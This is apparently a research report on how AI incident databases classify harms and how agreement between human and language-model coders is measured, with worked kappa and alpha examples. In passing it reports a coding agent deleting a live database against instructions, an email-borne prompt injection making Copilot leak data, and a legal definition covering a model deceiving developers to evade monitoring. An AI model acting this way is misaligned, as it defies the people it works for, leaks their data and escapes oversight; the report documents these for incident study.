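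Timing does little to distinguish the incidents, because 958 of the 988 are coded "Post-deployment". The causal taxonomy was first used to classify risks that researchers had written about, and many of those risks arise before a system is in use. Incidents reported in newspapers mostly involve systems already in use. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether risk taxonomies can be adapted to incidents. MIT's taxonomy suggests they can, but timing, one of its three causal facets, becomes nearly useless.

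### MIT's domain tree and severity ratings

The other half of MIT's scheme is the domain taxonomy, a tree of seven domains and 24 subdomains (the AIID's page lists 23). The Dutch case's primary code came from this tree. The tree and the causal facets form a typical mixed design, but they are less independent than they look.

The "Misinformation" domain covers false content that AI systems produce inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation goes under "Malicious actors and misuse". The tree therefore divides false content by intent, which the causal taxonomy already records as a separate facet. An analyst who wants all incidents of false content has to search two branches. With a single branch, the analyst could still use the intent facet to separate inadvertent cases from deliberate ones.

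Some subdomains also combine very different harms. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes impersonating someone for money, cheating on coursework, and making sexual images of someone to humiliate them. The largest subdomain, with 253 incidents, is "Lack of capability or robustness", which describes a fault in the system, so a fatal car crash and a wrong answer in a homework app could both have that code.

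The domain tree has no field for the harmed party, but some subdomains imply whether the harm is to individuals or to society. "False or misleading information" is mostly about people who come to believe something untrue, while "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" is about the effect on society when people no longer share the same facts. AIAAIC's taxonomy similarly separates personal from public health, but these two subdomains are in the same domain, so a roll-up combines them. A coder who may choose only one must decide whether the individual or the societal harm matters more.

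MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* began with ten harm categories based on CSET's taxonomy and later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of thirteen. A language model rates each incident's severity separately for each category, on five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic".

The thirteen scales are parallel, so the model can rate the debts and the discrimination in the Dutch case separately. However, "Negligible" covers both trivial harm and no reported harm, so the ratings can't distinguish the two. The tracker also omits harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. This is hard to avoid when rating one incident at a time, but it means the ratings miss some harm to society.

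### Flat facets

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is a form for reporting incidents. Perset and colleagues started from 88 criteria in four existing sources, including the AIID and a database of product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that they considered essential. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The OECD's policy listing, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, describes the framework as non-binding.

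Harm type is a flat list of seven values plus "other": physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, and human or fundamental rights. The submitter may choose several. Severity has five values ("hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster"), so one field records both whether harm occurred and how bad it was. The form also allows several severity values, which is odd because a single event can hardly be both a hazard and a disaster.

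A field for affected stakeholders comes closest to recording harm level. Its values are consumers, children, workers, trade unions, business, government, civil society, the general public and "other". The field is optional, and its values overlap, since a child can also be a consumer. Like the invented faceted codebook, the form doesn't link particular harms to particular stakeholders. "Breadth of deployment", another optional field, ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. It measures how widely people use the system, which can differ greatly from how far the harm spreads. For example, a single deepfake from a little-used tool might damage an election.

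*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the most recent scheme, covers a narrower kind of incident. It catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. One yes-or-no facet separates events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to make no changes, which counts as harm. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which counts as a demonstration. Another facet records how the event became public.

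A coder enters one value for each of these facets:

- **Disclosure class:** an attack in the wild, a failure with no attacker, a responsible disclosure or a research demonstration.
- **Realised harm:** yes only if a real party suffered a consequence.
- **Autonomy:** one of four levels, from assistant to fully autonomous.
- **Causal role:** whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or the source only drew a response out of the system.

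Other facets allow several values, including the part of the system involved (twelve options) and the safeguards in place. Kumar and colleagues also assign codes from a list of ten risks for agents by OWASP, a software security organisation. The 451 records to which the list applies average 2.14 codes each. One code, "Cascading Failures", covers faults that spread between agents, sessions or workflows, not harms that cause further harms, such as debts that lead to divorces.

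The registry has neither a tree of harm types nor a facet for harm level. Its scope excludes deepfakes and the kind of non-generative scoring model that the Dutch tax authority used. It handles missing information more strictly than the other schemes do. If a source does not mention something, the coder enters "unknown", so readers can see how little the public record contains. Safeguard performance is unknown for 390 of the 487 records, and the tools available to the agent are unknown for all 487. A well-defined facet can therefore contain no information, which is a reason not to judge a scheme by its number of fields.

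### Categories with legal deadlines

A wrong code under the EU AI Act could make a company miss a legal deadline, whereas in the schemes above it distorts a statistic. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes. Sidhu and colleagues list these outcomes and the time limits for notifying the authorities.

| Outcome | Time limit for the report |
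|---|---|
| (a) Death of a person | 10 days |
| (a) Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| (c) Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The four categories resemble the OECD's definition of an incident but set higher thresholds and leave out near misses. They form a flat list, and no rule limits an incident to one category. If a faulty AI system permanently shut down a power grid and a hospital patient died as a result, the incident would fit both (a) and (b), and the provider would presumably have to meet the two-day deadline. Category (a) has two deadlines, so a code that records only the letter does not determine which one applies. If an injured person dies a few days later, the deadline changes even though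 the category stays the same.

The list doesn't record harm level, though it can be partly inferred from the categories. Category (a) covers harm to individuals, while disrupted infrastructure affects whole communities. A case like the Dutch one would probably come under (c), with a 15-day reporting deadline, and the category would not distinguish one mistreated family from 26,000.

California's SB 53 sets reporting deadlines by urgency instead of the type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody gets hurt.

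The EU duty has no practical effect yet. *Article 73* of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and its formal starting date was 2 August 2026. But an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the criteria for which systems count as high-risk, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

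The amendment did not clearly postpone the reporting duty itself. The consolidated wording in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 73, which contains the duty, is in a different chapter. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, nevertheless gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reporting. Those dates are probably right in practice, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little effect until the rules that define those systems apply. The European Commission has published a draft reporting form for providers and intends to align its approach with the OECD's framework (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

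### The schemes compared

"Partly" in the last column means that an analyst can work out the harm level for some incidents from a field or category intended for another purpose.

| Scheme | Design | Harm categories | Labelling rule | Harm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Facets, one of them a two-level harm tree | Tangible and intangible, each with subcategories and "Other" | Several harms per incident | Partly, from the harmed entity |
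| Goals, Methods and Failures | Three linked facets with open lists | None | Several labels per facet, each "known" or "potential" | No |
| AIAAIC | Two-level harm tree, with an actual or potential facet | 9 types, 69 specific harms | As many as apply | Partly, mixed into the harm types |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Three flat facets | None | One value per facet | No |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Two-level tree that mixes harms and causes | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | One primary subdomain, others optional | Partly, from some subdomains |
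| MIT severity ratings | Parallel five-level scales | 13, originally 10 | One rating per category | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | 29 criteria, mostly flat facets | 7 types plus "other" | Several types per incident | Partly, from an optional stakeholder field |
| Agent Incident Registry | Flat facets | No tree; harm realised or not | One value on some facets, several on others | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Flat list | 4 | Any one category triggers a report | Partly, from some categories |

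## How agreement between coders is measured

Two people who code the same incidents with any of these schemes will disagree about some of them. Reliability is the extent to which coding gives the same results when other people repeat it. Validity is the extent to which the codes describe what they are supposed to describe. Coders can agree perfectly on codes that are wrong. In the Dutch benefits case, for example, two coders who had read only headlines about a racist algorithm might both record the algorithm as the cause of every family's debt, although at least one mother received her repayment demand before the tax authority adopted the model.

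Reliability still matters for validity, because if two coders enter different values in a field that has one correct value, at least one of them is wrong. For this reason, *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management* (Ross and Plunkett, 2004), which uses examples from Britain's railways, treats agreement on individual cases as a precondition for validity.

The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that a coder who repeats the work gets the same results, even if they are wrong. Replicability means that different coders, working independently from the same instructions, get the same results. Accuracy means that the codes match a trusted standard. Such standards rarely exist, so most studies measure replicability. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested language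 models as coders and measured their stability by running each model three times on the same incident. It also compared the models' codes with labels that two expert reviewers had agreed on, which comes closer to measuring accuracy.

A test of replicability is useful only if the coders work independently. Krippendorff warns that agreement looks better than it is if the coders are close acquaintances, discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme has a similar problem, because its coders consult the codes others gave to earlier incidents.

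### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of incidents that two coders code identically. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one involved financial loss. Both answer yes for 45 incidents and no for another 45, so percent agreement is 90%. They disagree on the other 10, and each coder answers yes for five of those.

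Some of those matches would have occurred even if the coders had ignored the reports and answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the product of the two coders' rates of using a category, summed over all the categories. Here each coder answers yes half the time, so Pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree only as often as chance would predict.

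Now suppose the coders look for a rare harm, such as damage to the natural environment, in the same 100 incidents. They again disagree on 10, with each coder alone answering yes for five, but both answer yes for only two and no for 88.

| | Common harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders answer yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both coders answer no | 45 | 88 |
| Only one coder answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
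| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Each coder now answers yes 7 times out of 100, so Pₑ = 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87. Chance agreement is high because both coders nearly always answer no. By chance alone they would disagree on about 13 incidents, compared with 50 for the common harm. They actually disagree on 10, which is a small improvement over chance.

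### Why rare harms score badly

The same 10 disagreements reasonably produce very different scores. At least one coder found environmental damage in 12 incidents, but both found it in only two of them, so the two coders would produce quite different lists of environmental incidents. The 90% mostly reflects how easy it is to rule out environmental damage in incidents such as a chatbot inventing a citation.

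Artstein gives an extreme example in which annotators of scientific text had to mark sequences where a gene gets a new name. These sequences made up about 200 of more than 19,000 tokens (words or similar units). Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 tokens would still agree on 98% of the text, because both left it unmarked.

A low kappa for a rare harm is therefore a reason to doubt the yes codes, but it is weak evidence about how carefully the coders worked. Kappa is also unstable when a harm is rare. If both coders had coded yes for two of the 88 incidents they both coded no, kappa would have been 0.39 instead of 0.23. A database of a few hundred incidents may contain only a handful of cases of a rare harm, so whether the category looks usable can depend on a couple of records.

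In *Can nonclinicians classify medication discrepancies as accurately as clinical pharmacists?* (Brady, Simon and colleagues, 2022), a pharmacist and two research assistants sorted 945 discrepancies between medication lists into eight types. For the type "Other", agreement beyond chance was only 0.31, although there were just 12 disagreements. In all 12, the pharmacist chose "Other" and the assistant chose "Omission". A physician reviewed these cases without knowing who had chosen which type, and agreed with the assistants every time. The low score correctly showed that the coders used "Other" differently, but it didn't show which of them was right.

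Wallace and Ross argue that the common coefficients are problematic and that simple conditional probabilities better describe what people want to know. In the rare-harm example, if one coder answers yes, the probability that the other does too is 2 in 7, or 29%. If one answers no, the probability that the other agrees is 88 in 93, or 95%. The two figures show that the coders agree far less often on yes than on no, which a single coefficient can't reveal.

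Rare categories also distort agreement figures for whole facets. In MIT's causal taxonomy, 97% of the incidents have the timing value "Post-deployment". Two coders who each assigned that value to a random 97% of incidents would still agree about 94% of the time, so 95% agreement on timing would be only slightly better than chance.

### Weighted kappa

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is reasonable for types of harm, which have no natural order, but not for severity. If one coder rates an incident 2 out of 5 and the other rates it 3, they nearly agree. Weighted kappa gives each pair of ratings a cost:

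κ_w = 1 − (total observed cost ÷ total cost expected by chance)

The most common version, quadratic weighted kappa, weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings. A disagreement between ratings of 2 and 3 has a weight of 1, and one between 1 and 4 has a weight of 9. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

Suppose two coders rate 100 incidents as minor, serious or severe. They agree on 90, with 30 at each level, and each coder gives the higher rating in five of the other 10. If all 10 disagreements are between minor and serious, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.92. If all 10 are between minor and severe, it is 0.71. Ordinary kappa is 0.85 in both cases, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the coders differed by one level or two.

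### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two coders and needs a code from both of them for every incident. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of coders and tolerates gaps in the data. It also allows for different kinds of disagreement. The formula starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between codes that different coders gave to the same incident. Dₑ is the average disagreement between codes drawn from the whole pool, regardless of incident.

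The smallest worked example in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each give 10 items a 0 or a 1. They match on six items and differ on four. Their 20 values include 14 zeros and six ones. For two observers and two categories, the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the number of values, d is the number of items on which the observers differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of zeros and ones. This gives 1 − (19 × 4) ÷ (14 × 6) = 0.095. Meg and Owen agree 60% of the time, but hardly more than chance would produce, because only one item got a 1 from both of them. On the two 100-incident examples, alpha is 0.80 for the common harm and 0.24 for the rare one, almost the same as kappa.

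Alpha and kappa differ when one coder uses a category more often than the other. Suppose two coders both answer yes for 35 incidents and no for 35, and split on 30. If each coder answers yes in 15 of the splits, kappa and alpha are both 0.40. If the same coder answers yes in all 30, kappa rises to 0.45, even though the coders now differ consistently in how they read the codebook. Alpha stays at 0.40. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa for this reason. Its baseline depends on how often each coder uses each category, so it can be higher when coders disagree systematically. Alpha's baseline pools all the codes, regardless of which coder assigned them.

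The chance correction estimates how often the codes would match if they had nothing to do with the incidents, because a coefficient needs some zero point of that kind. Critics also doubt whether chance belongs in the calculation at all, since a trained coder who reads a report isn't guessing, but the correction doesn't assume that anyone is.

For ordered categories, alpha uses a distance that grows with the gap between the ratings. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 if every disagreement counts the same and 0.76 if the order of the ratings counts, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart. An alpha for severity is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which distance it used.

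### Thresholds

Krippendorff's usual rule is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and not to rely on anything lower. Many studies that use kappa follow a more generous scale by Landis and Koch, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low to rely on under Krippendorff's rule. Brady and colleagues used both scales in the same study, one for alpha and the other for kappa.

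The minimums of 0.80 and 0.67 are conventions with no mathematical derivation, and the right minimum depends on how the codes will be used. More coding errors are acceptable in a rough chart of trends than in a system that decides which incidents a regulator investigates. Showing that agreement is significantly better than chance is not enough. Hayes and Krippendorff call that test irrelevant because the question is whether the remaining disagreement is small enough to tolerate.

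A coefficient from a sample is also an estimate. Hayes and Krippendorff recalculated the alpha of 0.76 on 10,000 random resamples of the ratings. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81, so the data would probably meet a minimum of 0.70 but not one of 0.80. The uncertainty is much greater in small samples. In MIT's test, which used 10 incidents, moving one incident to another category changes percent agreement by 10 points. MIT's 100 severity ratings are less informative than ratings of 100 separate incidents would be, because each incident got 10 ratings and ratings of the same incident aren't independent.

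Measured agreement also depends on the coefficient used. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, computed 20 coefficients on each of four data sets and got very different values from the same data. A sensible minimum is to publish percent agreement beside a chance-corrected figure, as Tegegne, Tu and colleagues (2026) plan to do in a project that maps emergency-response terms to the International Classification of Diseases. Publishing the full table of each coder's choices is better still, because readers can then calculate any coefficient.

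### Several codes per incident

These formulas assume that each coder gives an incident one code. AIAAIC's scheme lets coders assign as many harms as apply, so an analyst has to decide how to score two coders' lists that partly overlap.

One approach is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa or alpha for each, which shows which categories coders apply inconsistently. Combining the categories can make agreement look higher than it is. If two coders each pick one of 24 subdomains and choose different ones, they disagree completely, but they both answer no to 22 of the 24 questions and so appear to agree 92% of the time.

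In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, a study of outdoor-education accidents by Goode, Salmon and colleagues, 14 risk managers coded 10 incident reports with a three-level tree that had 325 codes at its narrowest level. The managers used between 9 and 25 codes per incident on average, so nearly all the possible agreement was on codes that nobody had chosen. Goode and colleagues therefore counted a code for an incident only if at least one manager had selected it.

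Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004), in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, discuss problems with using correlations, indices of concordance and corrections for chance to measure agreement on incident codes. An index of concordance is the number of agreements divided by the number of agreements plus disagreements. The index depends heavily on whether a code that neither coder chose counts as an agreement. If one coder gives the Dutch case "financial loss" and "discrimination", and the other chooses the same two codes plus "psychological harm", they agree on two codes and disagree on one, so the index is 0.67. In a scheme with 24 codes, counting the 21 that neither coder chose as agreements would raise it to 0.96.

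Correlations can mislead even more. Ross and Plunkett cite a data set on root causes in which the coders' overall patterns had a correlation of 0.837, while their agreement on individual cases was only 0.42. If two coders each find discrimination in 20 of 100 incidents, their totals match exactly, but they may have chosen different incidents. A search for discrimination cases would then return different records depending on who did the coding, even though a chart of the totals would look reliable.

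Another approach keeps each coder's list whole and measures the distance between the lists. Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes that either coder used. MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", multiplies the Jaccard similarity by a factor before subtracting it from 1. The factor is 1 if the lists are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in some other way, and 0 if they share nothing. Krippendorff's set difference is the number of codes that only one coder used, divided by the combined length of the two lists.

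| Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Krippendorff | Jaccard | MASI | Exact match required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss, discrimination | Financial loss, discrimination, psychological harm | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Financial loss, discrimination | Discrimination, psychological harm | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Financial loss | Discrimination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any of these distances can go into the formula for alpha. A more lenient distance reduces both observed and expected disagreement, so it doesn't necessarily raise alpha. But two studies that report "alpha" for multi-label codes may have measured quite different things.

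In a design with one row per harmed party, codes can be compared only for parties that both coders listed. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (Krippendorff, 2004) addresses a similar problem in text analysis, where coders may disagree about both which passages to code and how to interpret them. For incidents, it seems best to report agreement on the list of parties first, then agreement on the codes for the parties that both coders listed.

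### Partial credit in trees

In a hierarchical taxonomy, two coders may choose different subdomains within the same domain. An analyst can calculate agreement separately for each level or give partial credit for a shared domain. Partial credit works like weighted kappa. For example, a match on the subdomain might score 1, a match on the domain alone 0.5, and no match 0.

Suppose a taxonomy has four domains with five subdomains each, and coders use all 20 subdomains equally often. Out of 100 incidents, two coders choose the same subdomain for 60, different subdomains in the same domain for 20, and different domains for 20. Kappa is 0.58 for subdomains and 0.73 for domains. It is 0.65 if different subdomains in the same domain get half credit. The same codes therefore fall below or above Krippendorff's lower threshold, depending on which figure the study reports first. The choice of half credit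 is also arbitrary, and a larger credit would have given a higher kappa.

Partial credit makes sense only if neighbouring categories are similar. MIT's domain tree puts false content in different domains depending on intent, so two coders who disagree only about the author's intent would get no credit. Two coders who choose "False or misleading information" and "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" would get some credit, although the first category covers harm to individuals and the second covers harm to society.

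### Why one headline figure can't compare a tree with facets

Suppose a faceted scheme has five facets and two coders agree on each one 90% of the time. If disagreements on different facets are independent, the coders agree on a whole record 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. This is lower than, say, 70% agreement on a single-label tree. But someone who wants to know which sector the incidents occurred in needs only the sector facet, on which the coders still agree 90% of the time. A question that uses two facets, such as how many incidents harmed organisations in public administration, depends on agreement on both, which occurs 81% of the time.

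Disagreements probably cluster in incidents with thin or confusing reports. If all the disagreements fell on the same incidents, 90% of whole records would match. If no incident had more than one disagreement, only 50% would. The percentage of whole records that match therefore depends almost as much on how the disagreements are spread as on how many there are.

An average agreement of 90% for the facets and 70% for the tree does not show that the facets are better, because choosing among three values of a facet is usually much easier than choosing among 24 subdomains. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how fine the distinctions are. An average can also hide an unreliable facet. For example, four facets with an alpha of 0.95 and one with an alpha of 0.30 average 0.82, which is above Krippendorff's threshold. Krippendorff's method evaluates one variable at a time, so a faceted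 scheme should have a separate coefficient for each facet.

### What a fair comparison needs

A tree and a faceted scheme can be compared fairly only on the same incidents, because the mix of incidents affects the agreement scores. MIT's 10 test incidents included one from each of its seven domains and one more from each of the three most common, so they were spread more evenly across domains than the incidents in the full database. This lowers chance agreement on domains, so the same percent agreement would give a higher kappa than it would on a random sample of the database.

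A fair comparison of agreement under hierarchical and faceted schemes needs the same coders, equally trained on both. Students coded incidents for CSET's first taxonomy, while a language model codes them for MIT's, so a gap between the two agreement figures could come from the coders rather than the design. However, a coder who has already sorted an incident with the tree will remember it when filling in the facets. Half the coders can therefore start with the tree and half with the facets, with a gap of some weeks before they switch.

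Finally, researchers have to compare the schemes on the same question, such as "Did this incident involve discrimination?" Before coding starts, they write a rule that turns each scheme's codes into a yes or no. For a single-label tree, the answer is yes if the coder chose the discrimination category. For the facets, it is yes if the coder included discrimination among the types of harm. The researchers then calculate alpha for each scheme's yes-or-no answers, with a confidence interval for the difference in alpha.

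In the Dutch case, two coders might both believe that discrimination occurred, but with a single-label tree one might choose "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and the other "Loss of human agency and autonomy". Their labels would then conflict on whether discrimination occurred, whereas their facet codes would probably agree. The tree's label would show which harm a coder considered most important, but a facet with five types of harm would not.

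Researchers should compare the two designs on several questions that analysts actually ask, because a single question can favour either design. If a scheme can't answer one of the questions, they should report that as a result instead of dropping the question. They should also report how many yes answers each scheme produces, since a scheme that rarely produces a yes tends to have a lower alpha for the same number of disagreements. Finally, they should report coding time. If coding with facets takes three times as long, the same budget would pay for a second and a third coder on every incident in the tree, which might remove much of the tree's disadvantage.

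## How well coders of AI incidents agree

Only a few research groups have measured how well coders of AI incidents agree, and most of them tested fewer than 200 incidents. Their agreement coefficients range from 0.31 for severity ratings to 1.00 for sorting 20 incidents into six classes. Coders generally agree fairly well on the kind of incident and much less well on how serious it was. No published study seems to have tested trees and facets on the same question, so it is still unknown which leads to better agreement.

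### Two experts and ten incidents

The MIT tracker uses a language model to code incidents, and in June 2026 MIT published a pilot study comparing the model's codes with people's. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the AIID's reports on the same 10 incidents. They followed the same instructions as the model and had to ignore anything they knew from other sources. For each incident, they chose a domain, a subdomain and three causal values, rated the severity of 10 kinds of harm, and picked one of four risk levels based on the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable.

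The reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. Both are low, especially since weighted kappa penalises small differences only lightly. The severity figure may be low partly because most incidents involve only a few of the 10 kinds of harm. Most of the 100 ratings were therefore probably at the bottom of the scale, where a match adds little to kappa, and a few disagreements about whether a harm occurred at all could have lowered the figure.

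MIT measured agreement on domains, subdomains and causal facets as the percentage of exact matches, without correcting for chance. The lack of correction matters most for the entity and timing facets, where one value covers most incidents.

MIT attributes the disagreements to incomplete reports, categories that call for judgement and differences in the reviewers' experience. With two reviewers and 10 incidents, the pilot cannot show which cause mattered most.

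### Eight models against the experts

MIT compared eight language models with the consensus the reviewers reached after discussing their disagreements. Four came from Anthropic, two from Google, and one each from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

On most of the scheme, the models agreed with the consensus about as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. All eight models exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on the causal facets, and several did on severity. On domains, most were about level with the reviewers, and the models that fell short on subdomains did so by about one incident in 10. The exception was the EU risk level, where four of the eight models had a negative weighted kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

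MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for the EU risk levels they assigned, mainly where those levels differed from the consensus, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the reviewers' agreement with each other on every part of the scheme. MIT tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents it used to develop them, which weakens this evidence. MIT plans to hold back some human-coded incidents for later checks.

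The comparison also favours the models because the reviewers were compared with each other, while the models were compared with the reviewers' consensus. Suppose the reviewers matched on six of 10 domains and settled the other four by adopting one reviewer's choice or the other's. On average, each reviewer would then match the consensus on eight. A model that matched it on six would equal the agreement between the reviewers but would be further from the consensus than they were. On its *Incident View* page, MIT describes the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. That is a fair description of the pilot, but it doesn't mean that the model codes as well as an expert.

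A model can also match the experts well but code inconsistently from run to run. Over MIT's three runs, Opus 4.6 repeated its own codes 94% of the time on average. Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time, although it was one of the three best models at matching the experts on severity.

Severity was already a weak point in an earlier version of the tracker. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius, who built the tool, estimated from spot checks that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. These differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantitative ones. A few ratings differed by much more, and Mylius traced some of these to sparse or inconsistent reports.

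### Two models and 9,001 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of agreement, using DISC, a data set of 9,001 incidents merged from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident from the database records and the full text of the linked articles. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a fixed 10% sample, about 900 incidents. The scheme is faceted, but one facet, risk type, consists of the 24 subdomains from MIT's tree.

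Across three runs, Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for risk type, 0.76 to 0.83 for the harmed party, and 0.86 to 0.92 for the organisation that provided the system. It was 0.73 to 0.80 for "impact layer", which records whether the harm first arose in the system's own output, in people's use of the system, or in wider systems such as the labour market. Kappa for the organisation that deployed the system ranged from 0.66, just below Krippendorff's lower threshold, to 0.84, above the higher one.

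The codebook probably explains why the models agreed better when choosing among 24 risk types than among three impact layers. For risk type, it has six tie-breaking rules in a fixed order. The coder first decides whether a person deliberately used AI to do harm, which settles whether the incident belongs under malicious use. Later rules separate, for example, wrong information from wrong actions. For impact layer, the coder has to judge where the harm began. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous diet and a user follows it, the harm might have begun with the bad answer or with the user's trust in it.

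The codebook also requires coders to support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the sources, and to enter "unknown" when they can't find one. This should improve agreement by ruling out guesses. But two coders who both enter "unknown" also count as agreeing, even though an analyst learns nothing about the incident from their agreement.

A person checked 100 of the incidents, and the kappa between that person and Opus 5.5 was 0.92 across the labels. This is reassuring, but agreement on one facet could still be poor, since the figure covers all of them. The figure may also be too high if the calculation pooled the labels. Nobody would confuse a company's name with a type of harm, so combining them makes agreement by chance look less likely than it is.

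### How the number of categories changes the result

Allmendinger and colleagues built DISC to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused. They compared the risk type of 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They count an incident as unmatched if the company had not disclosed that type of risk by the time the incident began or in its next regular filing.

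They repeated the comparison with coarser categories. "System failures" are incidents in which a system breaks down, makes an error or is attacked. "Social system harms" are damage to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power.

| Categories used for matching | All incidents unmatched | System failures unmatched | Social system harms unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
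| 24 subdomains | 50.0% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 42.3% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 25.5% | 20% | 33% |

The incidents and the filings are the same in every row. With seven domains, a company that warned investors about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as having warned them about damage to the information ecosystem, because both belong to the "Misinformation" domain. Social system harms are still more often unmatched than system failures at every level, but the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13, so any report of its size should include the number of categories.

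Coders tend to agree more when categories are coarser, so a team that chose its level of detail to get the highest kappa could end up with reliable codes too coarse to answer its research question. Allmendinger and colleagues kept the 24 subdomains because the seven domains merge harms they wanted to tell apart.

They also checked whether incidents and filings matched by category described the same harm. Opus 5.5 and a third model, Claude Fable 5.1, each read 94 matched incidents alongside the relevant passages from the companies' filings. Each model judged that the passage described the harm in 89 of the 94 cases. The two agreed 98% of the time on whether the passage fitted the incident, and 88% of the time when they also had to say whether it was specific or general. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 for both questions. Misfits were so rare that the models would have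 agreed on the first question most of the time by chance.

### Tests without a published coefficient

Abercrombie and colleagues tested the AIAAIC taxonomy in nine rounds between February and April 2024. The working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, using a tool that calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. They use the average alpha as a performance indicator and expect it to rise as the taxonomy improves, but they did not publish the average.

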